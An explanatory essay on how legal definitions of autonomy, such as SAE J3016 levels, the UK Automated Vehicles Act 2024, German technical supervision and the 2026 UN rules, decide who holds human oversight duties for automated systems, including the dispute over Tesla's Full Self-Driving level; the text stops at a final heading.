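# How legal definitions of machine autonomy decide where human oversight duties apply

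## What a legal definition of autonomy does

Laws in many countries require a person to watch, approve or stop a machine, or require the machine's maker to build it so that a person can. These human oversight duties appear in rules for self-driving cars, weapons, medical software, automated trading and computer decisions about people's loans, jobs and benefits. Hardly any of them cover every machine, because legislatures see no need for a person to supervise something like a thermostat. Drafters therefore have to specify which machines are covered, and they usually do so by defining a word such as "autonomous" or "automated". Whether an oversight duty applies to a given machine then depends on that definition, often on a few words of it.

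### Trigger, duty and duty-holder

A rule of this sort has three parts. The trigger is the condition in the definition that makes the duty apply. The duty is what somebody has to do, such as posting an attendant or fitting a stop button. The duty-holder is whoever has to do it, perhaps the maker, the owner or the person sitting next to the machine.

Suppose a town requires whoever makes a robotic park mower autonomous to ensure that a person can stop it at any moment. The by-law's definition of "autonomous" and its exemptions determine who has this duty, even when the mower and the danger to people in the park are the same. If an autonomous mower is one designed to cut grass unattended, the manufacturer has the duty and must build in a remote stop. If it is one set to run unattended, the duty falls on the parks manager who turned that setting on. If it is one that actually runs with nobody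 in sight, the duty falls on the contractor who left it running. If the town exempts any mower whose manual tells the user to keep watch, the manufacturer can add that instruction, and then nobody has the duty.

American states have assigned responsibility for self-driving cars to different parties. *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019) collects state rules from 2017 and 2018. Arizona directed traffic citations to the person testing or operating the vehicle. Georgia chose the person who causes the vehicle to move, and Texas chose the owner of the automated driving system. Tennessee made the system itself the driver once it is engaged, which gives the duty to something that has no money and no licence to lose.

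### Automation, autonomy and self-government

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human formerly carried out. Cruise control fits this definition. Chesterman uses "autonomous" more narrowly. A driver using cruise control supervises it and remains in active control of the car, whereas an autonomous vehicle can make decisions without the driver's input and may have no driver.

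Philosophers mean more by "autonomy" than engineers or lawyers do. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and it first described cities that made their own laws. Kant later applied it to persons, who as rational beings give themselves the moral law. *Autonomy*, a short 2020 guide from the University of Queensland, points out that even a hospital patient can fall short of this standard through illness or economic pressure. Engineers require only that a system sense its surroundings and act towards goals that other people have set, without real-time interaction with an operator. Chesterman's legal definition is similar, in that an autonomous AI system is typically one that takes decisions "without further input from a human". The word "further" matters because people always build the system and switch it on, so a legal definition has to fix the moment after which the absence of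 human input counts.

Courts can apply this thinner sense without settling anything about machine minds. Chesterman discusses a 2019 case before the Singapore International Commercial Court in which programs run by Quoine and another firm had traded cryptocurrency with each other. A defect in Quoine's software made it carry out seven trades at about 250 times the market rate, at a loss to Quoine. Quoine wanted to undo the trades on the ground of mistake, which depended on what the other side had known. The judge held that the programs had no minds and could know nothing, and so looked at what the other side's programmer had known when he wrote the software. The programs had traded without further human input, and the court could decide the case even though they had no self-government.

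The line between autonomy and automation is less clear. Chesterman would not normally call a program autonomous if it only applies rules that humans wrote. He is interested in tools, such as machine learning, whose conclusions nobody can attribute directly to a human author. But a program can act without further human input and still fail this second criterion. Australia's "Robo-debt" program of 2015 calculated and collected welfare debts by fixed rules. The rules transcribed the statute incompletely, and about one in five people received a debt notice in error. When a notice went out without an official looking at it, the program acted without further human input, although humans had written all its rules. A legislature that wants its oversight duty to cover such a program should be wary of limiting the duty to systems that learn or adapt.

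### Where Chesterman locates the gaps

Much existing law assumes that a human is at the centre of the activity. Chesterman worries that when a machine takes that place, public bodies lose control of an activity they would normally control. He sees the problem as whether, how and with what safeguards people hand decisions over to the machine, which varies with the decision, rather than as some mysterious quality inside the machine.

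He thinks the gap on the roads is practical. Civil liability mostly works, since negligence, product liability and insurance can shift the cost of a crash from drivers to manufacturers. Criminal law works less well because most traffic offences are written for a human driver. His main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking, but that function was switched off. Uber had hired a safety driver to intervene but had no system to alert her, and police thought she had most likely been watching a streamed television show. She was legally the car's driver, although she had hardly acted as one in the twenty minutes before the crash.

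The objection to autonomous weapons is moral, so better engineering does not answer it. Many people hold that a human must make the decision to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Chesterman compares this with the long effort to regulate mercenaries, and concludes from that history that some functions are inherently governmental and a state cannot delegate them to contractors or machines. When public authorities use algorithms to make decisions, the concern is legitimacy. Using an algorithm may treat a person merely as a means, even if the algorithm is accurate, so the law tends to allow it only if people can protect their rights, in some cases by taking their objection to another human.

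The typology, which Chesterman kept in *Autonomy* (2021), a chapter of his later book, matters for drafting because a better automatic brake may replace a watchful person if the concern is crashes, but not if the concern is moral. Real cases do not always fit a single category. Robo-debt, for example, was a failure of legitimacy and also, more obviously, a failure to calculate correctly.

A duty-holder may also use the machine's autonomy as an excuse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a tax authority whose AI model profiled people in a discriminatory way. The authority argued that it had broken no duty because no human had personally decided to discriminate. This argument is weak against a duty to achieve an outcome, such as lawful processing of personal data, because choosing to use the model was itself a decision about the processing. It is stronger when the duty requires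 only care and skill, since the authority can try to show that it took reasonable precautions against a model it poorly understood.

### Four questions for comparing definitions

Definitions written for cars, weapons and welfare offices look hard to compare. Four questions bring them onto the same footing.

A legal definition of autonomy determines what a court or regulator has to examine. It may turn on design intent (what the maker says the system is built to do), capability (what the system is able to do, whatever the maker intended), permitted configuration (the tools, permissions and approval settings with which it runs) or actual use. In Tempe, the design assumed an attentive driver but the actual use did not supply one, so whether the system counted as autonomous would depend on the test. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* against confusing a system's capacity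 for autonomy with the absence of a human. A car at the top of the motor industry's SAE scale can drive itself anywhere, but its occupant may have legal reasons to stay involved in the driving. Each test has a weakness. Design intent depends on the maker's own account, and a capability test can cover machines that are always supervised. A user can change a configuration the day after an official approves it, and actual use is often clear only after an accident.

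Whether a machine counts as autonomous also depends on whether the definition applies to a whole system, a task, a decision or a single action. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator. If its task is to carry the cabin to the requested floor, no human takes part, now that elevators no longer have operators. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger does most of the deciding and the elevator only carries out the choice. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a car that waits for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. There is no single answer to whether the car as a whole is autonomous. According to the University of Queensland guide, people who call an aircraft autonomous are using shorthand for certain functions they have deemed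 critical. In a statute, the drafter decides which functions are critical.

The third question is which human contribution prevents the trigger from applying. The usual terms are a person *in* the loop, who must approve each action before it happens, and a person *on* the loop, who watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux restate the difference in causal terms. They treat the human in the loop as a gate, without whom the process yields no output, and the human on the loop as a switch, able to stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. One test is to imagine that the person falls asleep. The process halts if the person was in the loop and continues if the person was on the loop or had no role.

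Writers use "in the loop" differently. Crootof and colleagues include people who are on the loop, and people who are ineffective, because lawmakers so often insert a human without making sure that the human can do the job. Baum and Laux's gate test does not measure quality either. It counts any compulsory sign-off, however routine, so a clerk who approves four hundred recommendations an hour is in the loop. Some definitions therefore require meaningful involvement by a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. This is harder to prove than presence, but a presence test is open to abuse. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that when a rule excludes systems in which a human plays a role, firms gain a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without giving details.

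A person may also set limits beforehand and then leave, for instance by capping what a program may spend. Baum and Laux treat this as a way of being on the loop in advance, provided that the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. They think it may remain workable when AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a goal over several steps, act too fast for anyone to follow. It is a separate question whether setting limits should keep an oversight duty from being triggered, since nobody has reviewed the particular action.

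Engineers have long described automation by degrees. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators control remote underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, extended the idea to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At level five of their scale, the computer acts if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. Baum and Laux observe that this looks like one more step up the scale, although the human's role has changed from approving an action to stopping it. A legal duty either applies or does not, so a legislature that borrows a scale must still choose the level at which the duty begins, and makers then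 have a reason to keep their systems just below that level.

The last question is who decides whether the trigger is met. The maker may classify its own product, a regulator may rule before sale, or a court may rule after somebody is hurt. *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (Borson and Xu, 2022) notes that under negligence law, a manufacturer does not learn whether its design was reasonable until there is a lawsuit. The answers to the four questions also interact. For example, if the trigger is design intent and the maker classifies its own product, the duty is close to voluntary.

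### Why each sector went its own way

Lawmakers mostly did not settle on a common definition of autonomy. Borson and Xu attribute this to path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to make later change difficult even when a better arrangement is available. They give the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Autonomy came as an improvement to machines that the law already governed, so self-driving cars fall under the law of cars and diagnostic AI under the law of medical devices.

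Each of those bodies of law usually regulated something different. Road law licensed drivers, and the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver", so the argument over automated cars became an argument about who the driver is. Medical regulators approved devices, and had to ask whether a piece of software counted as one. Financial regulators supervised firms. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has suggested it would be unlikely to excuse a firm because its AI acted autonomously, though a 2026 review left the point to future reform. Military lawyers reviewed weapons. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful.

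Borson and Xu compared aviation, motor vehicles and medical devices across two continents, and found that a shared aim such as fail-safe design can lead to quite different rules. Their argument is qualitative and partly a forecast. The EU AI Act of 2024 is a large exception to it, because the Act applies across sectors and makes autonomy part of its definition of an AI system. Elsewhere, most of the triggers for oversight duties still come from older regimes for machines with a recognised job, so no older regime covers a machine sold for no particular job.

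## Who performs the driving task and who takes over

Driving is a recognised task, and road law has always assumed that a person does it. When software takes over part of the driving, lawmakers have to say which parts remain with the person and who must step in if the software fails. Many of them borrow their terms from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a technical standard usually called J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. J3016 sorts driving systems by the roles of people and software but imposes no requirements, so legislatures have to attach the duties themselves. A successor has been in preparation since 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project entry from the German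 standards institute DIN.

### The driving task and its limits

SAE International defines the dynamic driving task as everything a person or system must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, accelerating, braking, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It also includes watching the road for objects, classifying them, and preparing and carrying out a response. It excludes choosing the destination and departure time, so a passenger who only types in an address is not driving.

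Software counts as driving automation only if it performs its part of the driving task on a sustained basis, responding to events on the road. Conventional cruise control meets the FAA's definition of automation but not this one, because it holds its speed whatever the car in front does. Automatic emergency braking does not meet it either, because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

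The operational design domain is the set of conditions the maker designed the system for, such as types of road, weather, speed or daylight. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that carries parts by day from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on prescribed roads only. A maker may set these limits because its technology does not work beyond them, or for business reasons such as managing risk.

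Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves that domain. A person may take over the driving or stop the vehicle, or the system may stop it. The stop is meant to achieve a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually better, but the definition also allows a stop in the lane.

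### Six levels from three questions

The J3016 scale depends mostly on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who is the fallback.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver has one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
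| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person who is ready to take over |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 assign the driving task and the takeover in the same way, and differ only in their operational design domain. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, whereas a Level 4 system has limits. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build. SAE International insists that the level numbers are names rather than a ranking. A law that begins at Level 3 or 4 therefore selects vehicles by how they divide labour between person and machine, and may miss the most dangerous or most advanced ones.

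The levels also apply to individual features rather than whole cars. One car may have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, so its owner's role can change several times during one trip. The manufacturer assigns each level based on the feature's design intent, which can lead to disputes, especially about Level 2.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". Robotics researchers used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but other people began using it for anything automated. A car that relies on outside communication for important functions is not self-sufficient, and SAE International would call it cooperative. Some people reserve "autonomous" for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states have used it for roughly Level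 3 and above. The legal sense of self-government does not fit either, because even the most advanced driving system follows its users' commands. SAE International also rejects "self-driving", and it discourages "control" because the word has several legal meanings that have little to do with engineering.

### From watching to waiting

At Level 2 the driver must supervise the driving feature because it cannot recognise some events. The driver has to watch both the road and the feature, correct its mistakes and respond to whatever it misses, without waiting for an alarm.

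At Level 3 the driver becomes what SAE International calls a fallback-ready user, who need not watch the road but must be receptive. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. The user must notice a request to intervene, and also an obvious failure such as a burst tyre that makes the car pull to one side, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror. Until the request comes, the user is neither in the loop nor on the loop. A statute that requires "monitoring" would impose more than this role involves, while one that requires only "presence" would leave out the duty to be receptive.

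At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger who has no duty to take over and may sleep. The system may tell the passenger that the motorway is about to end, but it must be able to stop the car safely if nobody responds. SAE International classifies a system as Level 3 if it can park the car on a hard shoulder but needs a person to take over where there is no shoulder.

The user also has less power to intervene at Level 4 than at Level 3. A Level 3 system must hand over at once when the user asks, but a Level 4 system may delay. For example, a car travelling in a close convoy may leave it before handing over, because a human might not be able to drive safely with such small gaps. The maker may also rule out a takeover by the user to reduce the risk of a crash, and some driverless vehicles give passengers only an emergency stop lever. Level 4 does not imply an override, so a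 legislature that wants people in the car to have one must require it expressly.

### A takeover request on a motorway

Suppose a Level 3 feature is driving a car at 54 km/h in dense motorway traffic, and the woman in the driver's seat is reading her email when a radar sensor fails. SAE International specifies only that the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover.

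At 0 seconds the system detects the fault and issues the request. It continues to steer, brake and watch the road, and it starts to slow down. At 2 seconds the woman, still the fallback-ready user, looks up. At 5 seconds she takes the wheel and the system disengages. She is now the driver, so she performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, and decides what to do next. The car still works, so she could drive home by hand, but she prefers to pull over. By 25 seconds she has brought the car to a minimal risk condition, stopped on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

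Now suppose she never looks up. After 10 seconds the car has slowed to 36 km/h and travelled about 125 metres. If it has what SAE International calls a failure mitigation strategy, it now brakes at 2 metres per second squared and stops in its lane after another 5 seconds and 25 metres. The car is then stationary 15 seconds after the request, with its hazard lights on and traffic coming up behind. J3016 does not treat this stop as fallback, and it does not require a Level 3 car to have such a strategy. A Level 4 system with the same fault would have to perform the fallback itself, whether or not she was awake, perhaps by switching to backup hardware and driving to the shoulder.

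### Who answers for the driving in Britain

The Vienna Convention requires a driver, and Article 34 bis now supplements that requirement. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares legal roles across countries, the article treats the requirement as satisfied while an automated driving system operates in compliance with the relevant rules, but does not declare the system to be the driver. National law must still determine who is responsible for the driving.

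Section 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out a two-part self-driving test. The vehicle must have been designed or adapted to travel autonomously using one of its features, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment, not an individual, controls its motion, and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. Parliament used "autonomously", "control" and "self-driving", which SAE International avoids, but defined them in terms close to those of SAE's J3016 standard. A Level 2 motorway assistant fails the test because the driver has to monitor. A Level 3 feature can pass because a person waiting for an alarm is not monitoring in this sense.

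A vehicle passes the test only if it was designed to drive itself and is capable of doing so. A driver-assistance feature does not pass merely because it turns out to drive well unattended. The Secretary of State decides whether a vehicle passes before authorising it, guided by safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

The Act creates the role of user-in-charge for features that need somebody in the car. While the feature drives, this person is generally immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car is driven, such as speeding. The user-in-charge keeps a driver's other duties, such as insuring the car, and must be qualified and ready to respond to a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request. The immunity ends when the time for responding runs out, even if the person has not touched the wheel. If the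 woman on the motorway had 10 seconds to respond, she would be immune while the car slowed down but could be prosecuted once it had stopped in a live lane.

While the feature drives, responsibility for how the vehicle behaves moves to a company, the authorised self-driving entity, which is named in the authorisation. *Automated Driving Roles* says that the entity must provide information and faces civil sanctions, and that the authorities can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They can therefore act on a fault that affects the whole fleet, which they could not do by fining one driver.

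A vehicle without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator as well. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during journeys, and must remain capable, financially sound and ready to oversee them. The authorised entity is mainly responsible if a driverless taxi runs a red light, while the operator is mainly responsible if the taxi breaks down across a junction and nobody responds. One firm could hold both roles. The operator's licence places the human oversight duty on an organisation, without requiring any particular person to watch a particular car.

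The Act has passed, but little of this applies yet because the government has not fully commenced the authorisation and licensing regimes. A pilot scheme provides permits for automated passenger services, and these permits can modify the rules for taxis, private hire vehicles or buses. A permit does not by itself make its holder an authorised self-driving entity or a licensed operator.

Not all other legislatures have moved the duty to a company. *Automated Driving Roles* lists Florida and Texas as states that treat the driving system, once switched on, as the vehicle's operator. Texas generally issues citations to the vehicle's owner or to the holder of a commercial authorisation. In Swedish trials, the person who activates automated driving counts as the driver until it ends, even if they are standing outside the vehicle.

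### Technical supervision in Germany

Germany allows vehicles to drive without a driver in approved operating areas, but its Road Traffic Act requires human technical supervision. The supervisor must be a natural person, who can approve certain manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and can deactivate the automated function. The vehicle's keeper, roughly the person or company that runs it for its own account, must ensure that someone fills this role. *Automated Driving Roles* explains that German law defines technical supervision by these functions, not by the supervisor's location, so the work may be remote.

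If a driverless delivery van can pass a fallen tree only by crossing a solid white line, it stops and proposes the manoeuvre, then drives round the tree once the supervisor has assessed and approved the proposal. In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for that manoeuvre and closer to a switch for the rest of the journey. The van would be at Level 4 under J3016 throughout, and that level alone does not indicate that the German rule requires confirmation. The rule requires it only for the few decisions for which legislators wanted human judgement.

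The supervisor, who approves a vehicle's manoeuvres, could have quite different duties from a remote driver, who steers it. Under a temporary German framework that runs from December 2025 to November 2030, a person who steers a vehicle from a distance counts as its driver and must meet licensing and suitability requirements. Switzerland and Japan have also created human supervisory roles for driverless vehicles.

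Technical supervision makes it easier than the UK's operator licence does to identify the human whose judgement mattered. It also creates a risk that the company will blame that human for a poor proposal from the vehicle. The keeper's duties reduce this risk, but a supervisor with a few camera images still depends on what the vehicle transmits.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets technical rules for vehicles, adopted two texts on automated driving systems. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 treaty. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 treaty, whose parties include the United States.

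Neither the UN Regulation nor the global technical regulation yet has the effect the news coverage suggested. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said entry into force was expected in roughly one month. But under the notification the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, parties to the 1958 treaty have six months to object to the Regulation, and it takes effect only if no more than one-fifth of them do. It is therefore not in force in December 2026. The global technical regulation works through national law. The American vehicle safety regulator NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of such a regulation, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

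The UN user roles resemble those of J3016. A driver performs part or all of the driving task in real time, a fallback user is responsible for taking over, and a passenger does neither. *Automated Driving Roles* notes that a user must be human, so software cannot be a driver in the UN sense, although it can be an operator in Florida. The UN fallback user must be inside the vehicle, whereas J3016 also allows a remote fallback-ready user, who would take over a Level 3 vehicle by wireless link.

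The system also has to check that the fallback user is ready. Before the system finishes switching off, that person must be correctly seated, able to take over and in contact with the steering control. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, includes a May 2026 amendment that adds wording about looking at the area relevant to driving. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an account of the global text by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, if the fallback user is missing or does not respond, the system must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state. This requires the manufacturer to provide the automatic stop that J3016 leaves optional at Level 3.

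The January 2026 draft regulation requires an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use, with evidence from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Auditors examine the safety management system that supports this case, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to the end of the vehicle's life. After sale, the manufacturer must monitor and report on how its vehicles perform, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

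These processes matter more in the new rules than strict pass-or-fail tests, as a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the session report. This emphasis makes sense because a car can pass every test on a fixed list and still meet something in traffic that nobody listed. The drawback is that the manufacturer writes the argument for its own product, so much depends on whether the assessors can find its weak points. They will also need to agree on what counts as enough evidence. The guidance on that subject was still a draft when the World Forum voted, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for further work in September.

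The UN rules place much of the human oversight before and after the journey. Engineers and auditors examine the system before anyone rides in it, and the manufacturer studies its performance afterwards. A human may have no role during the journey.

### The remote assistant and the sleeper

Two cases are hard to fit into these definitions. In the first, an example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. SAE International holds that she has only given advice and that the system still performs the entire driving task. Yet that task includes recognising and classifying objects, which the human assistant did in this case.

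The best defence of the classification is that the driving task consists of functions performed in real time, and this vehicle had already stopped and could wait. If the assistant steered or braked it herself, she would be a remote driver. If the system sometimes relied on her to perform the fallback, it would be a Level 3 system, regardless of how its maker had labelled it. The defence is weaker when the vehicle cannot wait safely, for example on a level crossing, because her answer then matters almost as much as a driver's reaction.

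Suppose the bag hides a block of concrete and the vehicle injures a cyclist. Under the UK Act, the assistant was not controlling the vehicle's motion, and since she had only answered a call, she was not monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. The vehicle was therefore travelling autonomously, and questions of responsibility would go to the authorised entity and the operator. If the operator had told her to watch this one vehicle continuously with her hand on a stop button, she would have been monitoring with a view to immediate intervention. The vehicle would then not have been travelling autonomously in the Act's sense, even though it drove exactly as before. In Germany, the answer would depend on whether the instruction she gave approved a manoeuvre that belongs to technical supervision. California distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. According to *Automated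 Driving Roles*, the state's final 2026 rules dropped a proposal for individual permits for assistants but kept the manufacturer's duties to train them and keep records.

The second case is a man who falls asleep behind the wheel while a Level 3 feature drives. SAE International defines a fallback-ready user as a person who is able to drive and receptive to a request to take over, and a man in deep sleep is neither. SAE still treats him as the fallback-ready user because it assigns roles according to the system's design and the instructions to the user, even when somebody performs the role badly. Otherwise, a car would change level whenever its occupant nodded off. However, this means a car can have a designated fallback-ready user when nobody in it is ready to take over.

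A law that only assigns the user a legal role can punish him afterwards for sleeping when he should be ready to take over, but it does not protect the traffic around him. The UK Act makes him answerable again once the transition demand has expired, which may deter him from dozing but won't wake him. The UN rules address the danger more directly by requiring the manufacturer to build a system that checks for a ready user and stops the vehicle if there is none, though the car may still stop in a busy lane. In a Level 4 car, the same man would be a passenger and would breach no duty by sleeping.

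## Who decides that a car is only assisting its driver

The sleeping man's duty depends on whether the feature is Level 3 or Level 4, and under J3016 the manufacturer decides which it is. SAE International describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level. The level follows the feature's production design intent, meaning how the manufacturer intends the finished product to divide the driving between person and software. A feature designed for Level 5 keeps that level even after it encounters a road it cannot handle.

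A car's level does not rise because it drives well. Suppose two manufacturers sell cars that steer through a city, stop at red lights and turn across traffic equally well. One tells its customers to watch the road at all times, and the other lets them read until the car signals the driver to take over. The first car is at Level 2, so its driver must supervise it constantly, while the second is at Level 3, so its driver need only be ready to take over. Some Tesla owners use the company's software for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but it is still a Level 2 system and they are responsible for the car throughout.

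The level also affects what the manufacturer has to build and whether it needs permission. SAE International expects a Level 3 or 4 feature to check that it is within its operational design domain and not to run outside it, but does not expect this at Level 2. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article by researchers who study how people work with automation, notes that Level 2 is the highest level many American states allow without formal regulation. A manufacturer that wants to avoid permits therefore has a reason to keep a person responsible for supervising the car.

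In its 2016 policy guidance, the US government told manufacturers to determine each vehicle's automation level in line with SAE's definitions. NHTSA was to review the result and advise them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. This is a weaker check than Britain's, where a minister decides whether a vehicle passes the self-driving test.

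### Widen and Koopman's argument

The best-known dispute over a declared level concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software. In 2021 Tesla was letting selected owners, reportedly about 2,000, try a beta version on public roads. It presented the software to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as Level 2. Widen, a law professor, and Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021) that it was Level 3 or 4.

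*Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?*, an essay published by JURIST in 2021, accepts the design-intent rule and applies it to the wording of Tesla's website. Tesla wrote that the system was designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Driving whole trips meets the requirement that the driving be sustained, and Tesla's phrase "almost all circumstances" describes a wide but limited operational design domain. If the person doesn't have to do anything, the software must perform the entire driving task and the fallback, which makes it Level 4. If Tesla did expect its customers to handle the fallback, the feature would still be Level 3, which California also regulates as autonomous.

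Under J3016, a feature designed for Level 4 is still Level 4, not Level 2, when a test driver supervises it during development. Tesla called these owners beta testers and told them to pay constant attention and be ready to act immediately. Stanford CIS (2021), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that California's legislature had described the test driver of an autonomous vehicle in similar terms, as someone who monitors the vehicle and can take over at once. On this view, the instruction to watch the road was evidence that Tesla was running a test rather than that the feature was Level 2.

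Widen and Koopman then applied California's rules, under which a vehicle at Level 3 or above is an autonomous vehicle and needs a permit. Tesla had a permit for testing with a driver, but only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees may test, and a designee drives the manufacturer's cars. The beta testers were driving their own cars, so they were not testing in the legal sense. Widen and Koopman concluded that Tesla had deployed autonomous vehicles without the separate permit for deployment. They thought the DMV would be justified in asking Tesla to show why the DMV should not seek an injunction.

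### What counts as the product

Tesla's best reply also starts from design intent. J3016 refers to *production* design intent, and in December 2020 Tesla had written to the DMV that the final release to the general public would be Level 2. In the website passage that Widen and Koopman relied on, Tesla also said that unsupervised use would have to wait for far greater reliability and for regulatory approval. Tesla could argue that it was designing and selling a supervised product, and that its hope of selling a different one later does not change what customers have bought.

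Widen and Koopman thought the letters left the matter unsettled. A November 2020 letter discussed the car's current capability, although its automation level depends on intent, and the December letter covered a final release that Tesla might never issue. In their JURIST essay, they reported finding no unambiguous statement that the beta itself was Level 2.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because Tesla keeps updating the same software in the same cars. Today's version can be seen as a finished Level 2 feature or as an early version of a Level 4 feature, and J3016's clause on design intent does not specify when that intent should be judged. Widen and Koopman are right that the presence of a supervising driver does not establish the level. Their argument from the website is weaker, since marketing copy may describe a car that the engineers have not built. Five more years of supervised sales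 have strengthened Tesla's reply, although the company has never given up its aim of removing the supervision.

### California and the name

The DMV did act against Tesla, but over advertising. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), issued on 16 December, announced the department's decision that "Autopilot", the name of Tesla's basic driver-assistance system, and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. An administrative law judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla stopped using that name in its Californian marketing, and had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*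 (2026), dated 17 February, confirmed that the department would suspend neither licence.

The statements the DMV objected to included the "no action required" sentence, which Widen and Koopman had used as evidence of Level 4 intent. The DMV treated it as false because cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when Tesla made the statement or at the time of the decision. Widen and Koopman had anticipated this, writing that if Tesla denied any Level 4 intent, its message to customers was misleading. The DMV's remedy corrects the message but does not change the driver's duty to keep watch. It may even help Tesla, since a product labelled "Supervised" is easier to defend as Level 2.

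Tesla is still fighting the finding. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, its lawyers argue that the DMV wrongly labelled the company a false advertiser (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). On 16 October a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Californian buyers to sue as a class over Tesla's self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). In Europe, Tesla now calls the software "Tesla Assisted Driving". In *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, Lambert (2026) attributes the change to German objections.

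### Supervised and unsupervised Teslas in late 2026

Customers' Teslas still need a driver who watches the road. On 21 October 2026 the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that owners would at first add their cars to the company's managed taxi fleet, so they would drive unsupervised only where that fleet operates. Tesla's Robotaxi service runs in six American metropolitan areas, mostly in small zones and on low-speed routes.

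In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Robotaxi still carries a safety driver. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give the DMV the data that California requires above Level 2. Widen and Koopman's argument applies better to these cars than it did to the customers' cars in 2021. Tesla already runs the service without supervision elsewhere. If the Bay Area cars use the same feature, its design intent is hard to describe as Level 2, and under J3016 the safety driver does not change the feature's level.

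### A Level 2 car before a jury

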